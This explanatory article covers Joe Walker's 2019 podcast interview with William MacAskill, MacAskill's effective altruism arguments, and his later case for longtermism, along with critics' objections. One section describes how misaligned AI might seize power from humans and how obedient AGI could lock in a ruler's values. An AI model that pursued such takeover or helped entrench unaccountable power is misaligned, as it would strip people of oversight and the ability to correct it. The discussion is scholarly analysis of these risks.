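# Joe Walker's interview with William MacAskill, and MacAskill's case for longtermism

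## What did Joe Walker and William MacAskill discuss in their interview?

Joe Walker is an Australian podcaster who interviews scholars, economists and public officials at length. His show began in May 2017 and had reached 195 episodes by November 2026, according to its Pod Engine directory entry, *The Joe Walker Podcast (Jolly Swagman formerly)*. It was still called The Jolly Swagman Podcast on 30 April 2019, when Walker released an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill about effective altruism and MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* (2015).

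Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reason to find and do what helps others most, and the movement around that project. MacAskill, then an associate professor at Oxford, helped start the movement. *William MacAskill*, a staff profile from his present employer, Forethought, lists four organisations he co-founded, including Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers.

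Judging by its published topics, the 2019 conversation covered existential risk briefly and did not cover longtermism, at least by name. Both ideas are central to MacAskill's later work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that making the distant future go better should be one of the main moral aims of people alive today. People can worry about existential risk without being longtermists, since extinction would kill everyone now alive.

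### The episode and its topics

The episode is number 63 on Walker's website and number 65 in the feed of *The Joe Walker Podcast*. It runs just under 39 minutes (2,332 seconds), which is short for Walker, whose previous episode, with the biologist Bret Weinstein, ran for three and three-quarter hours. The podcast's show notes, *Doing Good Better*, list eight topics with starting times. The last column below gives the time until the next topic or the end of the recording.

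| Start | Topic | Length (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|
| 3:27 | Why some charities are better to give to than others | 4:47 |
| 8:14 | How the effective altruism movement began | 6:13 |
| 14:27 | Why and when existential risks became a cause area | 1:45 |
| 16:12 | The diminishing marginal value of money | 3:12 |
| 19:24 | Why overheads are a poor measure of a charity | 4:09 |
| 23:33 | MacAskill's doubts about the ALS ice bucket challenge | 3:05 |
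| 26:38 | Common objections to effective altruism | 6:32 |
| 33:10 | Why not to follow your passions | 5:42 |

The notes list the topics Walker and MacAskill discussed, in order, but don't include a transcript. MacAskill had already published his reasoning on most of these topics, chiefly in *Doing Good Better*. The arguments below come from his published work, and readers would need the recording to check how closely he followed them in the interview.

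The Joe Walker Podcast's feed has no interview with MacAskill about his 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*. Its four episodes from 2022 are with the physicist David Deutsch, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the software designer Andy Matuschak and the economist Tyler Cowen. The only MacAskill interview in the podcast website's list of philosophy episodes is the one from 2019. MacAskill discussed the book on other shows, with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours (2022) and with Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*.

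### Why charities differ so much

*Doing Good Better* opens with the PlayPump, a children's roundabout that pumped groundwater as it turned. In the 2000s, donors spent millions of dollars installing PlayPumps across southern Africa. Each cost about $14,000, roughly four times as much as an ordinary hand pump, and produced less water for the same effort. Village women often ended up pushing the roundabouts themselves.

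MacAskill compares it with an unglamorous programme, treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms. In Kenya, the economist Michael Kremer and his colleagues tested textbooks, flip charts and smaller classes in randomised trials, in which chance decides which schools get help first. None of these improved test scores much. Deworming, which costs very little per child, cut absence from school by about a quarter.

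The charities in the PlayPump story bought different things, at different prices, for people with different needs. These differences multiply, so the charities' results could differ greatly without anyone being dishonest or lazy. In MacAskill's starkest example, training a guide dog and placing it with a blind person in a rich country costs about $50,000. By his figures, the same money would pay for about 500 operations on people with trachoma, an eye infection that slowly causes blindness and is common in some poor countries.

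Both of his examples need qualifying. Trachoma surgery mostly prevents further damage and does not restore lost sight, so "500 cures for one dog" overstates the gap. In 2015, the year the book came out, epidemiologists in London reanalysed the Kenyan deworming data and found errors and a weaker effect on attendance, especially in neighbouring schools. Researchers have argued about the trial ever since. MacAskill's general claim can still hold despite much of this, because it relies on gaps of tens or hundreds of times, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of five usually doesn't change the ranking.

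### What an extra thousand dollars is worth

Part of the gap between charities comes from who receives the money. Each additional dollar tends to do less for a person than the one before, which economists call the diminishing marginal value of money. A common way to quantify this is to assume that wellbeing u rises with the natural logarithm of annual income y, so that u(y) = ln y. On that assumption, doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of wellbeing, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $100,000 to $200,000.

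Take a gift of $1,000. The gain in wellbeing is ln(y + 1,000) − ln(y), which is the logarithm of new income divided by old:

- for someone on $1,000 a year, ln(2,000 / 1,000) = ln 2 = 0.693
- for someone on $100,000 a year, ln(101,000 / 100,000) = ln 1.01 = 0.00995

The poorer person gains about 70 times as much. This is less than 100, the ratio of the two incomes, because $1,000 is a large sum for the poorer person, so the last dollars benefit them less than the first. For a gift of one dollar, the ratio is almost exactly 100. MacAskill gives a similar figure in *Doing Good Better*, where he estimates that people in rich countries can do at least a hundred times as much good for others as for themselves with the same money. He compares this to a happy hour where a beer costs you five dollars and a beer for somebody else costs five cents.

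The logarithm is an assumption with some support. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, whose work MacAskill uses, found that reported life satisfaction rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of income, both within and between countries. Such surveys show only a correlation, and comparing them assumes that people in Malawi and Massachusetts use a ten-point scale in much the same way. A different curve would also change the size of the result, though hardly its direction. Economists often use steeper curves, and under u(y) = −1/y, a standard alternative, the same $1,000 does about 5,000 times as much for the poorer person.

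The same idea applies to choosing causes, which is presumably why Walker's notes link the two. When a cause already has plenty of money, others have probably funded its best opportunities. MacAskill's example is the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, one of the richest countries in the world. The disaster killed some 15,000 people and drew about $5 billion in donations, or $330,000 for each death. By comparison, he estimates that aid and philanthropy amount to about $15,000 for each death from poverty-related causes.

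### Overheads

MacAskill argues that overheads, the share of spending that goes on administration, fundraising and head-office salaries, are a poor way to compare charities. Donors often use the figure, which is easy to find and seems to measure waste. He imagines a charity that gives doughnuts to hungry police officers. Its director takes no pay and it spends only 0.1% of its budget on overheads, but it is still a bad charity because the doughnuts do hardly anyone any good. People choosing a computer, he adds, consider what it does and what it costs, not how much of the maker's revenue goes on administration.

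MacAskill's real examples give less tidy support to his case against judging charities by their overheads. Books For Africa, which ships donated books, had overheads of under one percent. Development Media International, which broadcasts health advice by radio in poor countries, had overheads of over forty percent. MacAskill thought the second was better value, since trials had found little benefit from textbooks alone, while a radio message that gets parents to treat a child's diarrhoea can save a life for very little money. A later randomised trial of the broadcasts in Burkina Faso, a large one with results published in 2018, found more visits to clinics but no detectable fall in child deaths. The overhead ratio was no guide to the effect of the broadcasts, and MacAskill's estimate was not a very good one either. His argument shows that donors should look at results, but getting trustworthy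 results is slow and expensive, which may partly explain why the ratio stays popular.

In 2026 The Joe Walker Podcast's *Sponsor Kit* listed Effective Altruism Australia among the show's advertisers, and Walker's episode notes for that June promote giving through it "with 100% pass-through", meaning that the whole donation goes to the charity. This appeals to the instinct MacAskill warns about, although the evaluator GiveWell picked the charities that receive the money for their results.

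### The ice bucket challenge

In the summer of 2014, people filmed themselves tipping iced water over their heads and dared their friends to do the same or donate. Within about eight weeks, the craze had raised $115 million for the ALS Association's work on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. MacAskill criticised the craze that August in an article for the news site Quartz, when the total was still a few million dollars.

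He worried that a campaign like this mostly moves donations around, because people have a rough budget for charity. He guessed that at least half the money would have gone to other causes anyway. He also worried about moral licensing, the tendency of people who have just done something good to feel excused from doing more. If people who pour a bucket of water over themselves feel they have been generous enough for the year, charities that ask for donations in December lose out.

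Supporters of the challenge could reply that it brought many new donors to a neglected illness. Their case grew stronger in 2016, within two years of the challenge, when the ALS Association announced that a research project that had received some of the money had helped to identify a gene, NEK1, that contributes to the disease. Later evidence also counts against MacAskill's first worry. The economists Kimberley Scharf, Sarah Smith and Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, in *Lift and Shift* (2022), followed British donors around major disaster appeals and found that the appeals raised total giving without taking money from other charities overall. The evidence for moral licensing has also weakened. MacAskill's book cites a well-known experiment in which people cheated more after buying environmentally friendly products, but a Czech team reported in 2019 that it had tried three times to reproduce the result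 and failed.

The gene discovery doesn't settle whether the money would have done more good elsewhere. *Doing Good Better* puts the cost of saving a life with malaria nets at about $3,400, and at that price $115 million would save about 34,000 lives. But this is a loss only if the money might have gone to nets. Most of the donors were answering a friend's dare, and it seems unlikely that many of them were considering a malaria charity instead. MacAskill's argument holds up fairly well as a complaint about how people pick causes, but it looks weak as a claim that this campaign did harm.

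### Careers and passion

Walker had covered careers before, in a June 2018 episode with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. MacAskill advises against the slogan "follow your passion" partly because few jobs match the passions people have. He cites a survey of Canadian students in which 84 percent had a passion, and about nine in ten of those passions were for sport, music or art. Only around three percent of jobs are in those fields. Someone who takes the slogan literally therefore competes with many others for few jobs, and the work would often get done just as well without them.

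Passions also change, and people underestimate how much their own will. MacAskill prefers to start from the features of a job that predict satisfaction in psychological research: independence, variety, a sense of completing something, clear feedback, and a feeling that the work helps others. He thinks interest tends to follow from doing engaging work well. His example is Steve Jobs, who told Stanford's graduating students in 2005 to find what they loved, but in his youth had been much more interested in Zen Buddhism than in electronics.

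The comparison of passions with jobs is slightly too simple, since a love of music can lead to work in teaching or software, which census data would list under other categories. MacAskill also thinks liking the work is relevant. He asks readers to weigh personal fit, or how good they are likely to become at the job, alongside the good they could do in it now and the options it would open later.

### How existential risk joined the list

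Effective altruism began with a focus on poverty. Two hedge-fund employees started GiveWell in New York in 2007 after they could not find out what their donations achieved. MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can in Oxford in 2009, and its original pledge was specifically about poverty in developing countries. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011, when the Oxford group needed a name for the organization that would house both Giving What We Can and the newly founded 80,000 Hours.

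Existential risk came in over the next few years, through a personal connection and through the method for choosing causes. Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre founded in 2005 by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had been writing about human extinction since 2002. *Doing Good Better* tells readers to judge a cause by its scale, how neglected it is and how much progress is possible, and those tests don't limit the answer to poverty. The book's closing chapter, published in 2015, lists catastrophic climate change and other global catastrophic risks alongside extreme poverty and factory farming.

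To extend his argument from bed nets to extinction, MacAskill also needs the concept of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. He introduces it with the example of voting. If one vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and the better result is worth $1,000 to each of 314 million Americans, or $314 billion in all, then the vote's expected value is $314 billion divided by 60 million, or about $5,200. The vote is therefore worth casting even though it will almost certainly change nothing.

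The same calculation can be applied to disasters. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many people with bed nets, at $3,400 a life, would cost about $27 million. Any project that achieved the reduction for less would be a better use of money, even for a donor who gives no weight to future generations. But the reduction is hard to verify. Kremer could count the children in a Kenyan classroom, but no trial can measure a small change in the probability of something that has never happened. Effective altruists who took up existential risk still used the early movement's calculations, but with much less evidence to support them.

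Counting future generations would make the sum far larger, which is the step from existential risk to longtermism. MacAskill had taken that step publicly before he met Walker. In 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), he discussed a "long reflection", in which humanity might spend hundreds or thousands of years on moral questions before spreading to the stars, to avoid taking its errors with it. The Walker interview covered existential risk for less than two minutes, between discussions of the movement's founding and the value of money. In July 2019, three months after the episode came out, MacAskill posted a proposed definition of "longtermism" on the movement's online forum.

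## Why does MacAskill think that AI could lock in values for the long term?

MacAskill makes his fullest case for longtermism in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours that August, he summarised the argument's three premises: future people matter morally, there could be enormous numbers of them, and people alive today can affect the world they will live in. AI is relevant to the third premise because MacAskill thinks that work on the goals of advanced AI is one of the few kinds of present action that will make a difference in the very distant future.

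### The three premises

To support the first premise, MacAskill imagines a hiker who drops some glass on a trail, where it will cut someone in a hundred years. The hiker should pick it up, even though the victim hasn't been born yet. One way to resist this is to discount wellbeing, counting it for less the later it comes. According to MacAskill, the American judge Richard Posner discounted it by about 2% a year in a book on catastrophes. At that rate, one death today matters as much as nearly 400 deaths three centuries from now, which is hard to accept. Economists have good reasons to discount money, since people in the future will probably be richer, but those reasons don't apply to pain.

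The second premise is mostly arithmetic. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and a typical mammal species lasts around a million years. If humans last that long, MacAskill says, there will be about 1,000 future people for every person alive today. His figure is cautious, because if the population stayed at eight billion and people lived 80 years each, 70 trillion more people would live over the next 700,000 years, or nearly 9,000 for each person alive today. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so the expected number of future people is very large even with a serious chance of early extinction.

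City Journal reports an objection to MacAskill's view from the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who finds it natural to think that killing 99 percent of humanity would be almost as bad as killing everyone. MacAskill thinks extinction would be far worse, because it would also prevent all the good lives that could have followed. He argues that if it is bad to create a life of pure suffering, it should be good to create a very happy one. Critics can deny this symmetry, because a child created to suffer would have a complaint and a child who never exists has none.

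MacAskill believes he can do without this argument. There will probably be a great many people in the future whatever we think about creating them, and they could live in a flourishing society or under a permanent dictatorship. But this reply depends almost entirely on the third premise, which is the most disputed. Extinction is permanent, while the effects of an attempt to improve life in the year 12,000 might fade, and nobody who made the attempt would live to find out. MacAskill calls this "a great objection". He answers that if future people count, donors who buy bed nets have the same problem, because they can't see the distant effects of saving a life either. That is true, but it only shows that everyone is guessing. He still needs an example of something people can do now that would last.

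### How MacAskill changed his mind

MacAskill was slow to accept longtermism. When he met Toby Ord in 2009, Ord worried that they should perhaps be working on existential risk instead of global poverty, and MacAskill thought this "totally crackpot". He took existential risk to mean extinction, so its importance seemed to depend on disputed views about unborn people. Economic growth or better education seemed a safer way to help future generations. There was also little to do about existential risk except talk. He sat through five-hour seminars at the Future of Humanity Institute on the ideas that became Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He would have guessed that the book might sell one or two thousand copies, but it had sold 200,000 by 2022.

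Over several years, MacAskill came to think that economic growth mostly brings forward a level of wealth that humanity would reach anyway, and that people can improve the distant future without increasing the number of people in it. Practical projects also appeared, such as screening wastewater for new viruses and testing AI models for deception. In 2017, he decided to concentrate on longtermism. Some people he respected then saw a 50% chance of human-level AI within five years. He looked into their arguments and wasn't convinced, but the reading led him to write *What We Owe the Future*.

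### Significance, persistence and contingency

In the book, MacAskill estimates the long-run value of an event by multiplying three quantities. Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds per unit of time, and persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the share of that time that depends on the event, because the state of affairs would not have existed then otherwise. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give the formal version. If the state lasts for a time T, and the event changes its duration by ΔT and its total value by ΔV, then:

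significance × persistence × contingency = (ΔV/ΔT) × T × (ΔT/T) = ΔV

The durations cancel, leaving the value that the event adds. When the outcome is uncertain, expected values and expected durations replace the known ones.

In an example with invented numbers, a reform adds 10 units of value a century for 50 centuries, and there is a 0.2 chance that it would not have happened without the reformers. The reformers contribute 10 × 50 × 0.2 = 100 units. Without them, the reform's expected duration would have been 0.8 × 50 = 40 centuries, so they add ten expected centuries worth 10 units each.

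Now suppose that other people would certainly have passed the same reform five centuries later, and that it would end on the same date either way. Contingency is 5/50, or 0.1, and the contribution is 50 units. If the reform lasts 5,000 centuries instead of 50, contingency drops to 0.001 and the contribution is still 50 units. Hastening a reform that would have happened anyway therefore has limited value, however long the reform lasts.

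MacAskill thinks that if their inventors hadn't made them, most inventions would soon have come from someone else. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Will MacAskill*, he said that Norman Borlaug, the plant breeder often credited with saving a billion lives, perhaps saved tens of millions, because others would soon have bred similar crops. A society that adopts better technology grows richer and stronger, so useful inventions tend to spread wherever they start. He sees less pressure on societies to adopt particular moral beliefs. About a third of Indians are vegetarian because of religious traditions thousands of years old. If the Industrial Revolution had begun in India, he suggests, the world might never have had factory farms.

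### Was the abolition of slavery contingent?

His main historical example is the abolition of slavery. The historian Anton Howes suggested it to him, claiming that slavery might have lasted decades or centuries longer, or never ended, without one particular campaign that began among Quakers in Pennsylvania and spread to Britain. Before the book came out, MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that this had "sounded like a crazy claim" until he read the research.

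The usual alternative explanation for abolition is economic. In 1944 Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued that Britain gave up slavery as its Caribbean colonies became less profitable and free-market ideas gained ground. Research in the 1970s disproved the claim about falling profits, as the historian Wyman-McCarthy (2023) explains in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*. The slave trade was booming when Parliament banned it in 1807, and MacAskill estimates that abolition cost Britain about 5% of national income through higher sugar prices. He also points out that petitions against slavery attracted almost no signatures in the Netherlands, despite its advanced commercial economy. Slavery existed in ancient Greece and Rome, China and much of the Islamic world, yet the historian Christopher Brown knows of no lasting moral campaign against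 it before the British one, according to the notes for Brown's interview with 80,000 Hours. MacAskill suggests that 50% might be a reasonable guess for the chance that a world with today's technology would have banned slavery.

The philosopher Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill tells a story about moral persuasion and leaves out revolution, war and politics. MacAskill's book discusses Benjamin Lay, an eccentric Quaker who harangued slave owners, at length but doesn't mention Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, or Abraham Lincoln. MacAskill explains in the book that enslaved people have resisted throughout history, for reasons that need no explaining, so he looked at what was unusual about Britain, where people who profited from slavery turned against it.

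That is a fair answer to why the British campaign arose. But to show that abolition depended on the campaign, MacAskill also has to consider how slavery might have ended without it. Haiti's slaves, for example, freed themselves by force before Parliament acted. His best reply is that earlier revolts, over thousands of years, had almost never destroyed slavery as an institution.

Wyman-McCarthy says that nearly all current scholars think mass opposition to slavery need not have happened. But Brown, on whose work MacAskill relies, emphasizes the timing more than the activists. Britain had just lost its American colonies after a war full of talk about liberty, and people with different aims found abolition useful. Lay died in 1759, almost thirty years before the mass campaign began. If timing mattered that much, present-day activists can learn less from the story than MacAskill hopes. He also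 admits that historians have only one case from which to judge what would otherwise have happened.

Even if MacAskill is right about abolition, the change has lasted about two centuries, and longtermists need effects that last for thousands of years or more. MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape now but which may soon set. In Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), Schliesser calls this pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" one of the contentious claims on which MacAskill's book rests. The history of abolition supports the idea that values can change, but MacAskill thinks they could stop changing because of AI.

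### How AI could make values permanent

Value lock-in is an event after which one set of values governs the world for a very long time, perhaps indefinitely. Many rulers have wanted this, but they died, their heirs wanted different things, or rivals overthrew them. MacAskill discusses these obstacles in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the most detailed version of his argument. He thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system about as capable as humans across most intellectual work, could remove all of these obstacles.

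The simplest obstacle to locking in values is that rulers die, and AI could remove it. An AI system is software, so its owners can move it to new machines when the old ones wear out. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could have trained an AGI to imitate him closely and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Medicine developed with the help of AI might also keep human rulers alive indefinitely.

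Heirs are a problem because parents and teachers pass on their values imperfectly. Software copies exactly. Suppose that a dominant government wants its constitution to last for ever:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI power over the police and armed forces, which by then consist largely of AI systems and robots.
3. It stores copies in several places, so that no single attack or accident can destroy them all.
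4. As later systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still follow the constitution.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means.

AI could also remove the threat from rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who can desert them, but an automated army that obeyed one person would not desert. A country with a small lead in AI might pull far ahead of the others if its systems sped up its research, including research on AI itself. With no serious rival at home or abroad, the values of whoever controlled those systems could stay in force.

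A ruler wouldn't need all this at the start. Someone whose power was secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks many rulers would try to lock in their values, since he knows of plenty who suppressed competing beliefs. He doesn't know of any who took power and then hired moral philosophers to improve their own beliefs.

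The economist Robin Hanson doubts that lock-in would be so easy. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of the 2022 book, he notes that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and software never ages, yet all of them change a great deal. He argues that immortality alone wouldn't keep values stable or let anyone take over the world. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument needs a scenario in which one AI system improves itself so fast that nobody can compete with it, and he considers that unlikely.

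The 2025 essay answers Hanson's point about stability better than his point about takeover. Engineers could correct the drift that Hanson describes by checking each new system against a stored original, but this requires them to give an AGI exactly the goal they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. On takeover, MacAskill offers several routes to lock-in besides a single runaway system, including treaties that AI systems enforce and distant star systems that are easier to defend than to conquer. He doesn't show that any one of these is likely.

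### Human rulers and misaligned AI

In the cases above, AI does what its controllers want. A misaligned AI has goals that its makers didn't intend, and might take power from humans to pursue them. Solving the alignment problem would prevent that kind of takeover, but it would also give a dictator the obedient AI needed to lock in their values. MacAskill thinks that even if engineers solved alignment, it would matter a lot who gets AGI first. He says he would have worried about AGI in the hands of Nero or Caligula even if it had obeyed them perfectly. People who expect any very intelligent ruler to reason their way to good values could disagree.

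MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that he put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 3%, with even odds that it would involve killing people. He saw such a takeover as more a problem of values than of extinction, because the AI systems would probably go on to build their own civilisation.

This is his reply to longtermists who want to prevent extinction and AI takeover but think that efforts to improve the values of a surviving society will have no lasting effect. Anyone who calls an AI takeover bad for the long term is judging that one future civilisation would be worse than another. MacAskill sees no good reason to accept that judgement but refuse to compare, say, a world dominated by China with one dominated by the United States. He allows that human societies may resemble each other much more than any of them resembles a society of machines, but thinks that human futures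 also differ enormously in value.

In the 2025 essay, he argues that extinction makes less difference than longtermists usually assume. He thinks another species on Earth would more likely than not rebuild civilisation eventually, and he gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of space if no species did. If both chances are one half, our part of space would stay empty in only a quarter of cases. If the replacements were as good as us, preventing human extinction would then be worth about 75% less.

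### What he has changed since 2022

MacAskill's views have changed most on timing. He had once argued that people should doubt they live at an especially important moment in history, because so few moments can be. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had noticed that on the spread of Covid, solar power and AI, people who reasoned from the details of a trend had made better predictions than those who expected the world to carry on as usual. He added that most forecasters with the best records don't share his new view.

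MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a colleague at Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. They estimate that AI systems become about 10 times more efficient to run each year, while the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold. If those trends lasted until AI matched the whole human research effort, AI's contribution would then grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human researchers. Institutions would not speed up to match, so they would have less time to respond to events. For example, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times faster.

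MacAskill now also prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in", which suggests a state that nobody can leave. His preferred term covers any event that could have gone otherwise and that predictably changes the value of the future for as long as civilisation lasts. On this view, a society can keep changing forever, but its general direction can still result from something that happened this century.

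His priorities have shifted as well. In his essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) compares ensuring that humanity survives with improving its future if it does. Suppose the chance of surviving this century is 80%, and a surviving civilisation would on average achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all of the extinction risk adds 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of that best value. Perfecting the futures in which we survive adds 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

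The result depends heavily on the 10% figure, which is a philosophical judgement. If surviving civilisations would achieve 80% of the best value, the two projects would be equally valuable, at 16% each. MacAskill also concedes that improving a surviving future is probably harder than preventing a catastrophe, so he claims only that the two have roughly similar priority.

One of his proposals is to give AI systems "good, reflective values" as well as making them accept human correction. That could itself lock in the opinions of whoever chose the values. MacAskill recognized this difficulty in 2022, when he wrote that society may need to lock in a few institutions to keep everything else open to change. His answer in 2025 is to aim for "viatopia", a condition from which society can reach a very good future without deciding beforehand what that future is. Existential risk would be very low,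 many moral views could flourish, and people would make large decisions slowly and after real debate. He doesn't say in the series who would have the power to keep the world in that condition. Hanson raised much the same problem about the "long reflection" in 2022, warning that an authority strong enough to hold off lock-in could also cause it.

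## Which objections to this reasoning has Walker's show aired, and how does MacAskill answer them?

Walker's 2019 interview covered common objections to effective altruism. The show notes don't name them but link to a debate between MacAskill and Giles Fraser, a priest and philosopher. Walker's guests raised other objections in 2022 and 2023. There is no known recording of Walker putting those to MacAskill, so the answers below come from MacAskill's conversations with other interviewers.

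### A child or a Picasso

The debate took place in London in 2015 before more than 600 people. Kamal Ahmed, who chaired it, described its central example in the BBC's *What’s the best way for Zuckerberg to give away his billions?* A building is on fire, with a child in one room and a Picasso painting in another, and you can save only one. MacAskill argued that it would be good to save the Picasso, sell it and spend the money on malaria nets, which would save far more lives.

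At MacAskill's figure of $3,400 a life, selling the painting for $10 million would save about 2,900 people, provided the rescuer is free to keep it and actually gives the money away. The child in the fire then differs from those people mainly in being close by. MacAskill thinks distance in space or time makes no difference to how much a life matters. Anyone who can explain why the child comes first may therefore also have a reason to put the present before the far future.

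Fraser thinks we are people, not algorithms, and that our loyalties are part of who we are, according to *Intelligence Squared debates effective altruism* (2015). For example, he thinks kindness requires spending a few hours with a bereaved friend rather than using the time to earn money for a good cause. He also doubts that anyone should spend decades in a dispiriting, well-paid job to fund deworming in Africa.

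Fraser's argument works better for the case of the friend than for the case of the fire, because the child in the fire is a stranger to the rescuer. To put the child first, Fraser needs a further premise, such as a special duty to rescue a person whom only you can reach. Many people believe in that duty and can still give generously to malaria charities the rest of the time.

In later interviews, MacAskill is more open to such duties than his answer about the Picasso suggests. He told Cowen that he isn't a utilitarian (someone who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing). Instead, he gives some credence to several moral theories and looks for a compromise between them. In Clearer Thinking's *Estimating the long-term impact of our actions today* (2022), he told the host, Spencer Greenberg, that we have special relationships with people alive now and may owe them something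 in return for what they have done for us.

He also separates longtermism from "strong longtermism", the view that the long-term future is the top priority rather than one of several. He thinks the strong view is more likely true than not, but he argues in public only for the weaker one. The weaker view conflicts much less with Fraser's loyalties. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that society spends perhaps 0.1% of its resources on protecting future generations, and that he would be very happy with 1%.

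Partiality can also extend to a whole species. In *Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, an episode of The Joe Walker Podcast recorded in April 2023, Walker asked the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer about a future in which AI wipes out humanity and replaces it with artificial beings who live far better lives. Singer said we should wish them luck. He rejected the philosopher Bernard Williams's view that humans should side with humans, and compared it to telling Russian critics of the war in Ukraine that they must back Russia. Walker described Singer as not entirely persuaded by longtermism, though Singer said he wasn't sceptical about the value of a long-term view.

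MacAskill told Cowen it was a toss-up whether a civilisation descended from humans would be better than one built by aliens. Cowen offered to bet 1,000 to 1 that MacAskill would fight for the humans in a war between the two. MacAskill replied that he gives weight to two moral perspectives. That makes his position hard to refute, since he can always give some weight to an objection like Fraser's. But he still has to decide how much, and he seems to have given it very little in the burning building example.

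### Can anyone put odds on the future?

In the fire, the rescuer knows roughly what each choice will achieve. Longtermists have to work with probabilities, and the physicist David Deutsch thinks many of those probabilities are meaningless. He explained why in *Against Bayesianism*, an episode of The Joe Walker Podcast released in April 2022. Bayesianism is the view that rational people believe things to different degrees, keep those degrees consistent with the rules of probability, and update them on evidence. Deutsch accepts the mathematics but denies that science works by raising our confidence in true theories. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that theories are guesses and that we keep the ones that survive criticism.

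Deutsch relies partly on a proof by Popper and David Miller from the 1980s. To illustrate it with a die, let h be the hypothesis that the die shows a six, and e the evidence that it shows an even number. Learning e raises the probability of h from 1/6 to 1/3. Popper and Miller split h into two claims that together are equivalent to it. The first, "h or e", follows from the evidence. The second, "h or not e", which here means "six or odd", is what they think h adds to the evidence. Its probability falls from 2/3 to 1/3 when we learn that the number is even. In general it falls by (1 − P(h|e)) × (1 − P(e)), which is never negative, so they conclude that evidence never supports the part of a theory that goes beyond that evidence. Critics deny that "six or odd" fairly describes that part. The dispute makes no difference to someone betting on a six, because the probability of a six has still doubled.

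Deutsch has a second argument, which is a bigger problem for longtermists:

1. The future of civilisation depends on what people will come to know.
2. Nobody can know today what people will discover later, because that would mean having discovered it already.
3. So nobody can foresee the parts of the future that new knowledge will affect, or even be sure which parts those are.

In 1900, for example, scientists had only just discovered radioactivity, so a forecast of energy production could not have included nuclear power. Deutsch adds that someone who had somehow known about nuclear power might have predicted no global warming, and would have been wrong because they could not have foreseen an environmental movement that turned people against nuclear power.

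Deutsch calls it prophecy when people claim to know such things. In his view, a legitimate prediction follows from a good explanation, one that is hard to change while still accounting for the facts, and it remains a conjecture. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years because they understand the process, but they can't do this for objects from outside the plane of the solar system.

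In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at one in six. Walker asked Deutsch whether estimates like this should help us decide which risks to address. "Basically, absolutely not," said Deutsch, who hadn't read the whole book but liked many of its proposals.

If Deutsch is right, longtermists can't multiply the number of future people by the difference a project makes to the odds of survival, because they know neither figure. Future people would still matter, and there could still be very many of them. MacAskill partly concedes that we can't know how many. He told Greenberg that there might be an annual extinction risk of, say, 0.1% that nobody can remove. Humanity could then expect to last about 1,000 more years. At around 100 million births a year, there would be 100 billion future people, or about 12 for each person alive today instead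 of thousands. Whether our descendants can lower the risk depends on what they learn, which Deutsch says we can't foresee.

Deutsch's argument is weaker against the two outcomes that worry MacAskill most, extinction and value lock-in. Deutsch told Walker that a society in which nothing changes is predictable for as long as it survives, while a society that keeps learning is not. Extinction would end the growth of knowledge, and lock-in would stop the growth of at least moral and political knowledge. The consequences of either are therefore easier to predict than those of a new school, though it is no easier to know how likely either outcome is.

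### MacAskill on made-up numbers

MacAskill agrees that people can't do these calculations well, but he thinks the theory behind them is sound. He told Greenberg that a perfect Bayesian would have an exact credence, such as 0.3729468, in every way the world could go. Real people who put numbers in a spreadsheet are doing something very different, so he wants them to use rules of thumb as well.

He gave a formal reason for caution, the "optimizer's curse". Suppose a donor compares ten projects, each worth 100 units, using estimates with random errors that have a standard deviation of 20. On average, the highest estimate will be about 131. The donor will pick that project and be disappointed, because the highest estimate is usually partly due to luck. MacAskill's remedy is to shrink large differences. If one cause looks ten times better than another, it might really be only five times better.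 He would make this correction only once.

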